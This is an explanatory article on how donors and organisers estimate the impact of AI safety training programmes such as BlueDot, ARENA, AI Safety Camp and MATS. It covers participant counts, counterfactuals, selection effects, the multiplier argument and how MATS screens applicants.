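# How the impact of AI safety training programmes is modelled and tested

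## Training programmes for AI safety work and their funders

AI safety training programmes are courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare people to work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some alumni do technical research, for instance on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Others advise governments or run the organisations that employ the researchers. Running such a programme is a form of capacity-building, which means increasing the number or ability of people who work on AI safety, rather than doing that work directly.

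Participants rarely pay for these programmes, so donors have to decide which ones to fund. Donors and organisers often model a programme's impact as the number of participants multiplied by the average difference it makes to the value of each participant's later work. The number of participants is easy to look up, but estimating the average difference means predicting careers that mostly haven't happened yet and judging how they would have gone without the programme.

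### Four types of programme

The easiest way into AI safety work is an open online course. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, runs several, and most people start with the one on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). According to BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* page, the course takes 25 hours, spread over either five days or five weeks. In each of the five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with about eight peers and a facilitator. BlueDot wants them to leave with a view on which threats matter and some concrete next steps. It can train many people because it runs many of these groups in parallel across time zones. Its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and it trained 3,500 people in 2024 alone, according to its *About us* page.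 The total is now about 12,000, including people who took courses on biosecurity.

Bootcamps are much smaller and teach a specific set of skills. The eighth edition of ARENA, a machine-learning bootcamp in London, ran for five weeks in May and June 2026. According to its impact report (ARENA, 2026), it received 571 applications, 27 people started and 26 finished. Participants spent a week each on neural networks, methods for analysing what happens inside a language model, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) and designing tests of models, then a last week on their own projects. ARENA's stated aims are to find strong participants, teach them the skills, introduce them to people in the field and speed up their move into it. ML4Good (2026) runs lighter bootcamps that last nine days and take about 20 people, with separate tracks for technical work and governance.

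Participants in AI Safety Camp do a project instead of following a curriculum. The camp runs online, part-time, for three months. People with a project idea and some research experience apply to lead a team, the organisers help them turn the idea into a plan, and the leads then choose their team members from those who apply. For the tenth edition, the leads chose 192 of 420 applicants. *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, written by one of the organisers, ranks the ways the camp is supposed to help. Learning by doing comes first, finding collaborators second, and the projects' own results third, because three months of part-time work "is not a lot of time".

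MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, is the most intensive of these. Its *Summer 2026* page describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest up to then. Fellows work full-time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor, typically a researcher at an AI company, a government institute or a safety non-profit, for at least an hour a week. Promising fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received one. The hope is that fellows become working researchers who publish, join a safety team or found one. The *Autumn 2026* programme added a track for founders and field-builders, so some fellows may go on to recruit and train others, which adds a step between the funding and any effect on AI. There are also policy fellowships of about this length. In 2025, 74 people took part in the three-month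 programme run by GovAI, a governance research centre.

### Who pays

BlueDot and ML4Good charge no tuition. ML4Good also provides meals and accommodation, though participants usually pay for their own travel. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, and also covers housing, food and travel.

Much of the money behind programmes like these comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, which paid for career advice, university groups, conferences and shared offices as well as training programmes. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, says it has 11 people, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking staff. MATS and BlueDot are among the team's biggest grantees, and ARENA also thanks Coefficient Giving for its support.

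AI Safety Camp operates on a much smaller scale. It asked donors on the funding site Manifund for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its twelfth edition, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund matching each donation up to a limit.

Bergal's case for spending on this scale starts from the multiplier argument. Spending a little time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life looks far better than spending that time on direct work oneself, because it adds a whole career. Bergal points out that this depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and on how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. In 2021 Bergal judged the capacity-building team to be several times as impactful as the technical grantmaking team, and perhaps ten times, and eventually moved to it full-time. Bergal now thinks that opportunities on the technical side have improved a good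 deal, but has no rigorous method for comparing the two and offers only intuitions. These views may well be right, but they come from someone who works on the capacity-building team, and a lot of money depends on a comparison that nobody has yet worked out in detail.

### How many people work on AI safety

Estimates of the size of the field are rough. The most recent full count appears to be Stephen McAleese's, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The total of about 1,100 compares with 400 in his 2022 estimate. McAleese listed the known organisations and made what he describes as an intuitive guess for each, after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

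The count is probably too low. It largely misses people at big AI companies who work on safety only some of the time, and it includes only 30 people at Google DeepMind, where one reader thought the safety team alone had more than 40. Another reader inferred that the present figure might be too low by 50 to 100%, because the new version had raised the figures for earlier years. That inference is weaker than it seems, because part of the increase came from a simpler model, which assumes that every organisation has been its current size since it was founded.

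Other figures have less method behind them. BlueDot's undated page *Startup studio* puts the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000 and calls for 100,000 by 2030. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggests that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

At McAleese's growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, the total would reach roughly 1,400 by autumn 2026. The programmes are large relative to the field. One summer cohort at MATS is equal to a fifth of the technical staff in the 2025 count. BlueDot has trained several times as many people as work in the field on any of these estimates, so most of its participants cannot be in full-time AI safety jobs.

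### From an application to lower risk

The main case for funding these programmes is what their alumni do afterwards, sometimes many years later, since running a class does not itself make any AI system safer. Fellows and project teams also produce some research during the programmes, and at MATS a fair amount. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, was in his first week as a student in 2015 when someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He began doing safety research on the side in 2022, paused his PhD, went through MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo. An evaluation the week after MATS ended would have been too early to count Apollo, because he was still a PhD student on leave.

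A theory of impact, which many organisations call a theory of change, describes the steps by which a programme's activities are supposed to lead to a better outcome. AI Safety Camp's theory is that people who try a project together gain know-how they can't get from reading and meet people they will want to keep working with, and that some of them then stay in the field. Every programme described above relies on some version of this chain.

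| Step | What organisers can observe | What they cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Application and selection | Who applied, how they scored, who got a place | How the people they turned away would have done on the programme |
| Training | Attendance, finished projects, participants' ratings of their own skills | How much participants would have learned anyway |
| Career change | Employers and job titles, for alumni who reply or whom staff can trace | Whether the same people would have taken the same jobs |
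| Useful work | Papers, citations, tools, policy advice | How much any of it helps with safety |
| Lower risk | Almost nothing | Whether a catastrophe became less likely, and by how much |

There is less evidence for the steps towards the bottom of the table, although most of the value is supposed to come from them. Most published evaluation therefore covers the first three steps and uses a job in AI safety as a proxy for everything after it. This is reasonable when no better measure exists, but it counts a researcher on a fruitless project the same as one whose work changes how companies test their models.

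Even a well-documented career change doesn't show what would have happened without the programme, which is called the counterfactual. ARENA's latest report shows why this matters. By the end of the course, 12 of the 26 participants either had full-time AI safety jobs lined up or were in hiring processes. The six with jobs had all confirmed their offers before the course began, so ARENA can't have got them the jobs, though it may have made them better at the work. Of the six in hiring processes, two were in processes that came about because they were at ARENA's London base. ARENA is right to distinguish these two from the rest, but calling them "counterfactual placements" slightly overstates the result, since they had not yet received offers.

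A programme's counterfactual impact also depends on when participants would otherwise have entered the field. Ariel Gil works at AI Standards Lab, which started as a project at AI Safety Camp. In a testimonial for the camp, he guesses that without it he would have found full-time work in the field at least a year later. If he is right, the camp's effect on his own career is that extra year or more, plus whatever the early start made possible, rather than every year he works in AI safety from now on.

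Comparing alumni with everybody else doesn't show whether a training programme works, because the programmes choose their participants carefully. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. MATS (2026), analysing its own admissions, reports about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants. The successful applicants already had stronger research records and better technical skills. If they later publish more than the rejected applicants, some of that gap, and possibly most of it, existed before the fellowship began. A difference that comes from who applied and who was chosen is called a selection effect.

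Attribution means deciding how much of an alumnus's later work to credit to a given programme, which is difficult because people tend to pass through several programmes in a row. Catherine, one of the people whose stories Bergal collected, found the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours before university, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, spent a summer on the ERA fellowship at the suggestion of someone in that group, went on to the GovAI fellowship and then applied for a job at Open Philanthropy. At least four organisations could accurately include Catherine in their impact reports, and a funder who added the reports together would count the same career four times. The programmes also feed into each other by design. ML4Good looks for applicants who have already taken a first step such as a BlueDot course, and it lists MATS among the places its alumni have gone.

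### What an estimate has to decide

Despite these difficulties, funders cannot wait for better evidence. They have to act on some estimate in every grant round, even if it is only a hunch. Their most basic choice is whether to fund a programme at all. To decide, they need an estimate of the programme's total effect, net of what participants would have done anyway, and some idea of what the same money would achieve elsewhere, such as by paying experienced researchers directly.

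Money to enlarge a programme pays for people who would not otherwise have got in. In summer 2026, MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. The case for a bigger cohort depends on how much people like them would gain from a place and whether there are enough good mentors for them, and the average record of past alumni is a poor guide to either.

Choosing between two programmes is even harder, because it requires measuring very different things in one unit of value. The $126,000 that AI Safety Camp sought for the basic costs of a whole edition would pay the stipends and computing budgets of about three MATS fellows. The camp is far cheaper per person, but MATS is at least as good value if a place there changes what someone goes on to do by a correspondingly larger amount. Attendance figures can't show whether it does.

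## The formula: participants times impact per participant

A programme's effect on one participant is the value of that person's later work with the programme minus the value it would have had without it. If someone's research turns out to be worth 12 units, and would have been worth 9 had the programme never run, the effect is 3. The unit can be anything a funder cares about, such as years of useful research. Adding up the effects on all N participants gives the total impact, I. The average effect per participant, A, is that total divided by N, so

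I = N × A

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has built cost-effectiveness models of several programmes, starts from an example of this kind. A programme supports 100 researchers, each of whom produces 0.6 units over a career with the programme and none without it. The benefit is 100 × (0.6 − 0) = 60. (The units are quality-adjusted research years, which weight a year of research by things like ability and topic.)

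This equation is true by definition, because A is the total impact divided by N. Anyone who knew the effect on every participant could add the effects up without using an average. The formula becomes useful, but can also be wrong, when A comes from somewhere else, such as a survey of some alumni, last year's cohort or a guess. Multiplying that figure by N assumes that it is also the average for these N people. Using the same A to forecast the impact of a larger cohort also assumes that the average won't change as the programme grows.

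*AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours' guide to careers in capacity-building, includes a short calculation of this sort. Nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is a cautious assumption rather than a measurement and may well be too low, so the estimate of nearly 100 careers is uncertain too.

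N also has to be the size of the group that the average describes. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people. Averaged over all of them, 100 careers come to about 1.4% of a career per person. Multiplying the 7,000 by the 10% would give 700 careers, seven times too many, because the 10% is not an average over all 7,000 people.

### Growth or depth

Total impact is the number of participants (N) times the average impact per participant (A), so it is zero if either is zero. Otherwise, the same percentage increase in N or A raises the total by the same amount. For example, a course with 100 participants and an average effect of 2 has a total impact of 200. Adding ten participants at the same average raises the total to 220, and so does better teaching that raises the average to 2.2. The choice between growth and depth therefore depends on which 10% increase is cheaper.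 If ten more places cost $50,000 and the better teaching costs $30,000, the organisers should pay for the teaching first.

Rewriting a curriculum costs about the same for 30 people as for 3,000, but everyone who takes the course benefits, so it is much more cost-effective for BlueDot than for a small bootcamp. The cost of an extra hour a week with a mentor, by contrast, grows with every fellow.

Sometimes one change raises N and lowers A. AI Safety Camp used to admit participants first and have everyone think up projects together. It then switched to its present system of project leads, which saved the organisers much work on applications and allowed the camp to grow a lot. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, the organiser thinks that something was lost when participants stopped creating the ideas together, but that the trade was worth it. That could easily be right, though nobody seems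 to have quantified the gain or the loss.

### Average and marginal impact

When the average changes with the size of the programme, the effect of adding one more participant is

dI/dN = A + N × dA/dN

Here A is the impact the newcomer would add at the current average, and N × dA/dN corrects for the change in that average. The correction can be large even when the average changes only slightly, because the change is multiplied by N, the number of participants.

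In a hypothetical cohort, three people gain 10 units each from a programme and twelve gain 2 each, for a total of 54. The organisers then add five places, and the people who fill them gain 1 unit each.

| | Original cohort | With five more places | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 20 | +33% |
| Total impact | 54 | 59 | +9% |
| Average impact | 3.6 | 2.95 | −18% |

A funder who multiplied the old average by the five new places would have expected 18 more units and got 5. The programme's record is accurate, but it describes the fifteen people who got in first, and three of them account for more than half of the total. (A later section takes up how common such lopsided distributions are.)

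Expanding the programme can still be worthwhile. Suppose the original cohort cost $540,000, which is $36,000 per place and $10,000 per unit of impact. The five extra places produce one unit each, so they match the original rate if they cost $10,000 each. They might cost less if the building and staff are already paid for. Growth would then be a good use of money, but an organisation that judged itself by impact per participant would turn the extra people away because they lower the average.

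In the example, the average falls only because the newcomers gain less, and the original fifteen lose nothing. The average could also fall because of crowding. If the five newcomers took up so much of the mentors' time that the top three people gained 8 each instead of 10, the total would be 53, which is less than before the expansion. Both kinds of decline look the same in the average. To tell which has happened, organisers need to check whether the people they would have admitted anyway still do as well as before.

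The Center for AI Safety assumes that the ability of marginal participants stays constant at events that don't select their participants, such as a social at a machine-learning conference. This assumption seems reasonable, but factors other than ability can still limit growth. The Center estimated that the social, at its actual budget of $5,200, was by far the most cost-effective of three events for professionals. But it expected the social to scale much less well than a workshop or a prize competition, so a funder couldn't expect the same return from spending $500,000 on socials.

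The distinction also applies to the whole field. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to a calculation that divided the research community's chance of averting a disaster by the number of people in it. The commenter thought 500 people would have well over half the chance that 1,000 would have. If so, the average overstates what one more researcher adds.

### Splitting the average into factors

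Since nobody can observe A directly, modellers break it into parts that look easier to estimate. For a programme that works mainly by conversion, where people enter AI safety work who would otherwise not have entered it, a natural version is

A = probability of conversion × years worked × value per year

If the probability is 8%, the duration is six years and the value is 1 per year (all invented figures), A is 0.48, or about half a year of work per participant. This leaves out people who would have entered the field anyway but entered sooner because of the programme. If 30% of participants start a year earlier than they would have, that adds another 0.3, so a model that counts only conversions can miss a good part of the effect.

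The years of work and the value per year should also be those of the people who join the field because of the programme, rather than those of all participants or of alumni picked as success stories. Suppose half of the participants do work worth 8 a year and would join the field with or without the programme. The other half do work worth 2 a year, and the programme raises their chance of joining by 20 percentage points. Across all participants, the average rise is 10 points and the average value is 5, which multiply to 0.5. The true figure is 0.2, because everyone who joins because of the programme does work worth 2 a year, so the modeller should multiply the 10 points by 2 instead of 5.

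Errors in the factors compound. Suppose that each of the three is uncertain by a factor of 3, so that the truth probably lies between a third of the best guess and three times it. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, since an overestimate of one factor can offset an underestimate of another. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, and independent errors add as the square root of the sum of their squares. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of

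3 raised to the power √3 ≈ 6.7

A best guess of 0.48 would then have a plausible range from 0.07 to 3.2, with the top about 45 times the bottom. If the errors all go the same way, for instance because one enthusiastic person made all three guesses, the result could be off by a factor of 27. Knowing N exactly doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

The same arithmetic can guide spending on evaluation. Knowing one of the three quantities exactly would only reduce the overall uncertainty from a factor of 6.7 to about 4.7. But if value per year were uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other two by a factor of 3, the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 16. Most of that would come from value per year, so better tracking of alumni's jobs would help little.

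AI Safety Camp commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its impact. Arb put the camp's costs at $60,000 to $300,000 a year, with about 100 participants, of whom 5 to 10% become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The fivefold range in cost and the twofold range in conversion rate compound into a tenfold range in the cost per new researcher, from $6,000 to $60,000. Arb's summary gives a narrower range of $12,000 to $30,000, which pairs the low budget with the low conversion rate and the high budget with the high one. That pairing makes sense only if a better-funded camp converts a larger share of its participants.

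Comparisons between programmes can be more reliable than the estimates themselves, because some errors affect both programmes' estimates equally. When the Center for AI Safety adjusted its model for researchers' changing productivity, people leaving AI research and the lower value it places on later research, the estimates for all three events fell about fourteenfold, so the ratios between them barely changed. Such ratios help a funder choose between two similar programmes, but they are little use for choosing between a programme and something quite different, such as paying experienced researchers.

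### Versions from other fields

Similar formulas are common outside AI safety. According to NCCMT, a Canadian centre for public-health methods, Abrams and colleagues defined the impact of a health intervention in 1996 as its reach times its efficacy. Reach is the percentage of the population that receives the intervention, so a programme that treats everyone in a small town scores higher than one that treats the same number of people in a city. AI safety programmes usually count participants instead, which suits them better because nobody knows how many people could do AI safety work.

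Development charities add costs to the formula. *Clarifying Cost-Effectiveness Assumptions for Graduation Across Funders and Implementers* (Hémono, Parrado and Wiegel, 2026), a presentation from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, defines cost-effectiveness as impact times reach, divided by costs. To calculate it, people first have to decide whether reach means the people a programme targeted or those it actually reached, which outcome counts as impact, whether the impact figure comes from a randomised trial or routine monitoring, and whether to include only the programme's own costs. The full framework has 22 such choices, 11 about impact and reach and 11 about costs.

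These choices can change the answer substantially. Village Enterprise, a charity that works with very poor households in East Africa, and HereWeGrow, an organisation that compares cost-effectiveness across a portfolio of programmes, used different assumptions to analyse the same trial in Ethiopia. HereWeGrow counted ten years of benefits and discounted future ones by 10% a year, while Village Enterprise counted five years and discounted by 5%. For a household that gains $100 every year, the benefit is worth about $614 today under HereWeGrow's assumptions and about $433 under Village Enterprise's. HereWeGrow's figure is 42% higher even though the yearly gain is the same. Village Enterprise had to write guidelines to make its own results comparable, even with seven randomised trials to draw on.

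Most of the 22 choices have a counterpart in AI safety training. One is whether to count what participants give up to attend. A bootcamp may be free, but someone who takes five weeks off work for it loses earnings, and when someone leaves a safety project for three months, the field loses some research. Another concerns leverage and funging, the framework's terms for how a grant changes what other donors do with their money. If another funder would have paid for the cohort anyway, the grant in effect bought whatever that funder paid for instead.

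### Arb's formula and the case for headcount

Arb Research starts from the output of the whole field instead of from one programme:

Field productivity = researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Effort means things like hours worked per week. Productivity is the quality of the work someone produces in a given time, and allocation measures how well researchers are matched to projects, with 1 as a perfect match. A programme's impact is the change it makes to this product. A programme can recruit researchers, make existing ones better, or help funders identify good ones.

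Arb decided to count only new researchers, partly because the number of researchers can grow without limit and the other factors can't. Hours in a day are limited, productivity has some maximum and allocation can't exceed 1. The argument comes from growth economics, and Arb quotes the economist Charles Jones in support. In the model in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021), people produce ideas and everyone can use the same idea at the same time. In the very long run, living standards then grow only as fast as the number of researchers allows, and that number ultimately depends on population. More education gives only a one-off improvement in researchers' quality.

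This is a weak guide to what a programme should do now. A ceiling makes little difference to a field that is far below it, and a 10% gain in productivity raises Arb's product by as much as 10% more researchers would. In Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about 20% of US growth since 1950, while rising education explains perhaps 25% and better allocation of people and resources probably more than 15%. Education and allocation have ceilings, but they still contributed a great deal for seventy years, which is longer than any AI safety funder is planning for.

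Jones attributes the largest share, perhaps 45%, to rising research intensity. Arb treats this as the counterpart of effort, but Jones means the fraction of the population that works in research. Persuading a software engineer to move into AI safety is much closer to raising that fraction than to population growth. So the history supports recruiting researchers, although Jones describes this category as limited.

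Arb's product also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles output if nothing else changes. Jones allows for people duplicating each other's work by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ. If λ is 1, there is no duplication penalty, and if it is 0.5, twice as many researchers make discoveries only 41% faster. Ideas can also get harder to find. Jones cites evidence that the research effort needed to double the density of a computer chip grew 18-fold over about fifty years from the early 1970s. Adding researchers can therefore have diminishing returns, although AI safety is a young field with many open questions, so it may grow a lot before either problem becomes serious.

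Machines might also do the research. Jones shows that growth can speed up dramatically once enough research tasks are automated, and human headcount is then no longer the only input that can keep growing. In 2021 Jones thought that replacing people in all tasks seemed "quite far-fetched", but it seems much less so now.

Arb's more practical reason for counting new researchers holds up better. Arb argues that a short camp probably can't change how hard or how well people work for the rest of their careers, and that those effects are very hard to measure. This simplification is sensible for AI Safety Camp but would work badly for a skills bootcamp such as ARENA. The six ARENA participants who already had confirmed jobs would add nothing to the estimated impact, even if five weeks of training made them all better at those jobs.

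### The multiplier argument

The belief that training programmes are cost-effective often rests on the multiplier argument. Asya Bergal estimates that recruiting an equally talented friend increases a person's impact by "almost a factor of 2". If both have 40-year careers and one spends two years recruiting the other, they contribute 78 years of work instead of the 40 that one would contribute alone, a factor of 1.95.

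The argument doesn't need a certain success or an equally good friend. Suppose that recruiting takes r years of someone's time and raises the chance that another person enters the field by p. That person would work for T years, and each year would be worth q times a year of the recruiter's own work. Recruiting wins if

p × q × T > r

With T at 40 and r at 2, p × q only has to exceed 5%, so making an equally able friend 6% more likely to join is enough. This low threshold explains much of the argument's appeal, but it depends heavily on T. If AI develops so fast that a new recruit has only five years in which to make a difference, the threshold rises to 40%. Bergal was asked about this in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) and replied that people often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, so most capacity-building still looks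 very good on short timelines. A quick start helps, but the recruit still has 35 fewer years in which to contribute.

One of Bergal's two premises concerns the direct work the recruiter gives up. If the recruiter is ten times as productive as their recruits, q is 0.1, and p has to exceed 50% even with a 40-year career. Bergal thinks that many marginal hires at organisations like Apollo and GovAI could found or help to lead a top capacity-building organisation, and would have more impact that way. The least direct work is lost when people like this leave it, since someone nearly as good could probably take the job. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bergal that he didn't know how many of them could do this, but that those who could should strongly consider it.

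Direct work can also recruit people. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic may train dozens of students while spending most of their time on research. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argued that movements in general attract more people if their members spend a large part of their time, perhaps half, on the work itself.

The other premise is that equally talented people are easy to persuade. An older version of the argument shows how much one can assume in making it. In *The haste consideration*, Wage asked readers to imagine spending two years persuading one person to devote their life to doing good, and then doing nothing further. If the recruit is at least as effective as the recruiter, and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, those two years achieve at least as much as the rest of the recruiter's life would have. Wage says that this is true by stipulation. His empirical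 claim is a guess that most people could find such a recruit in under two years.

Ryan Carey replied nine years later, in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, that recruiting gets harder as it goes on. Carey's best friends from school and a local group were easy to persuade and went on to do the most good. Later efforts had smaller effects and seemed less valuable than Carey's own direct work. So p is high for the first few people and then drops, which means the average over past recruits overstates p for the next one. Carey suggested that the right time to spend on recruiting might be a month for some students and a year for others.

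Carey also worried that recruits don't change course when the recruiter's ideas improve. A commenter replied with an example in which someone spends a year recruiting and gains two years of other people's work on a cause. Five years later the recruiter finds a cause ten times as good, but only a quarter of the recruits' work moves to it. That is half a year of work at ten times the value, so the recruiting still does five times as much good as a year of direct work on the old cause. Carey agreed that this made a big difference, but still thought recruitment a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because in practice recruits update their views only a little.

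Treating each recruit as the start of a chain of further recruits can also overstate the value of recruiting early. In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Tomasik gives an example of something that roughly doubles each year at first and then levels off at 50. Starting a year earlier raises the total over all 23 periods from 884 to 933, an increase of only 5.5% rather than a doubling, because it mostly brings forward growth that would have happened anyway. Tomasik makes an exception for the case where advanced AI arrives while growth is still steep. If only the first five periods count, the same head start raises the total from 28 to 51. So if such AI is only a few years away, each recruit can do less, but it is more important to recruit them early.

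### What the product leaves out

The formula counts only participants, so it misses everyone else a programme affects. AI Safety Camp gives personal feedback to everyone who applies to lead a project. It also emails resources to the applicants it turns down and introduces those who are interested to others nearby. The tenth edition turned down 228 people. If each of them gained a twentieth as much as a participant, that would add about 6% to the camp's total. Rejection may also discourage some of them, which would reduce the total. The formula also omits effects on people already in the field, who can gain new colleagues or lose mentors' time. A fuller model would include the effects on everybody, but most non-participants are much harder to trace than alumni.

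Overlap between programmes causes a different problem. Suppose someone takes both a BlueDot course and an ML4Good bootcamp, then joins the field. If they needed both to join, each programme has a counterfactual impact of one career, and the programmes' reports add up to two careers. If either would have been enough, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, although together they produced a career. No single figure per programme avoids this. A funder considering cutting one programme needs to know what would happen with the other still running, while a funder who might cut both needs an estimate for the pair. The Center for AI Safety says that its explicit models ignore interactions between programmes.

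The total also depends on whether one person's work changes the value of another's. Two alumni who solve the same problem don't do twice as much good as one. An alumnus also adds little by taking a job that an equally good person would have filled, an effect called displacement.

The original equation can account for harm, because the sum can include participants whose effect is negative. The expanded version can easily omit it, because a probability times a number of years times a positive value per year can't be negative. Arb Research explicitly assumes that more safety research is good and that the camp has no negative effects on its participants or on the field. Bergal lists several ways in which capacity-building can backfire, such as misrepresenting the key ideas or giving influence to people who make the field worse, but believes that the benefits have been substantially larger. One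 commenter on Bergal's post thinks that most capacity-building work undermines what other capacity-building has achieved. If that were true of a particular programme, its average impact per participant would be negative, and doubling the number of participants would double the harm.

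## Participants: how many a programme takes and how it picks them

A programme can count its participants, N in the formula, as the people who applied, started or finished. The number of applicants only shows demand. The numbers who started and finished were almost the same at ARENA's latest bootcamp, but they could differ widely in a free online course, where people lose no money by dropping out. Suppose 1,000 people start such a course, 600 finish and gain 2 units each, and 400 drop out and gain 0.2 each. The total gain is 1,280 units. If the organisers surveyed only finishers and multiplied their average gain by the number who started, they would get 2,000.

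Some people also take part more than once, usually in different programmes. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine "late-stage" fellowships, which could lead straight to a job. Of these alumni, 72 (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards, 80 (12.4%) had done one before, and 139 (21.5%) did at least one other, before or after. The 647 people therefore filled at least 786 places, so adding up the participant totals of all the programmes they attended would overstate the number of people by at least 21%. The true overlap is probably larger, because people are less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn.

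Clay counts 118 alumni of GovAI and 84 of the ERA fellowship, 202 in total. But 13 people went directly from one to the other, so if both counts include them, only 189 different people took part.

Clay doubts that so many second fellowships are efficient, since none of the nine is meant to be much more senior than the others. A commenter replied that a fellowship is a kind of career transition funding with mentorship, and some people may need six months of that instead of three. That seems plausible, and a second fellowship can be well worth funding, but its impact is only what it adds for someone who has already done one. If a person gains 3 units from the first and 1 from the second, the total is 4, but a model that credits each place with 3 gives 6. This matters more for some programmes than others. At ERA, 20% of alumni went on to another fellowship. At MATS, 7% did, and 15% had already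 done one before they joined.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed public account of selection is an unsigned analysis of MATS's internal records, dated 10 May 2026. Its author had applicants' scores and mentors' evaluations, and makes first-person recommendations for the next round, so was probably involved in admissions. Nothing in the analysis confirms this, and its conclusions may not be MATS's official view.

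MATS first reviewed applications centrally for its Summer 2026 round. Before that, each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a part of the analysis, gives the exact numbers.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36% |
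| Invited to a work test or interview, or ranked | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 6% |

Applicants first described their background and motivation, and chose broad tracks such as empirical research or policy. A language model screened out the few who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applicants against a rubric. For the empirical track, by far the largest, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The research mark fell by 15% if an applicant's experience was only adjacent to the work of the streams they wanted, and by 40% if it was distant. This stage removed about 60% of those who had passed the first screen. The analysis often gives the number who got through as about 600, but this seems to cover only the empirical track, which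 had 638 people in the final stage.

The people who got through then applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. Of the 189 people whom at least one stream ranked, 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. So screening with the language model removed most of the applicants, but mentors made the final choices, and their criteria varied by stream. Streams that study the inside of models put a lot of weight on mathematics, for example, while those working on how to control untrusted models gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills.

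### How well applications predict performance

Careful selection is worth the effort only if the applicants chosen do better work than the others would have. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet, so the evidence comes from three earlier cohorts.

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* estimates how much of the variation in these ratings could have been predicted from the applications. The raw figures for the three cohorts were 8%, 34% and 26%. The last two are too high, because the analysis used at least seven predictors for cohorts of only 67 and 55 fellows. With so few people, even random numbers would appear to explain a tenth of the variation or more. The usual correction lowers 34% to about 26%, and 26% to about 15%, which fits the analysis's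 own summary of at most about 25%.

Explaining a quarter of the variation in ratings is better than it sounds, because it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the prediction and the rating. Even the best ways of assessing candidates are only moderately correlated with job performance, according to Weronika Żurek's review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). Some of the unexplained variation is presumably noise in the ratings. Mentors' four scores mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that they record one overall impression.

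The coding test did worse. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test was a decent guide to who got in, since a randomly chosen admitted applicant had outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78% of the time. But the correlations between coding scores and mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. Pooling the roughly 200 fellows gives about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14. Among people admitted to MATS, then, coding scores had little or no relationship to mentors' ratings.

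Coding ability may still matter among applicants in general. When a programme admits only people with high scores, their scores differ too little to predict much, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. If scores follow a bell curve and a programme takes the top 6%, the spread of scores among those admitted is less than 40% of the spread among applicants. A correlation of 0.5 in the whole pool would then shrink to about 0.2 among participants, and the share of variance explained would fall from 25% to about 5%.

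Selecting on several criteria makes this worse. Someone who got into MATS with a weak coding score usually had another strength, such as an excellent research record. Weak coders among the fellows may therefore be better than average in other ways, which can hide a real benefit of coding skill or even make the skill look harmful.

The overall application score had the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream that sets its own five-hour research-engineering test. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the application score and results on that test, with a plausible range of −0.17 to +0.26. All 87 people who completed the test had already passed several rounds of selection, so this is weak evidence of whether the score could distinguish them from the applicants MATS had rejected earlier.

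The analyst recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight, which is reasonable if the aim is to choose among people who are strong in other ways. But *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams ranked five of the 14 applicants whom MATS let into the final stage of the summer 2026 round because of their coding scores, and none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who got through on the overall score. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that the test finds some people whom mentors want and the overall score misses.

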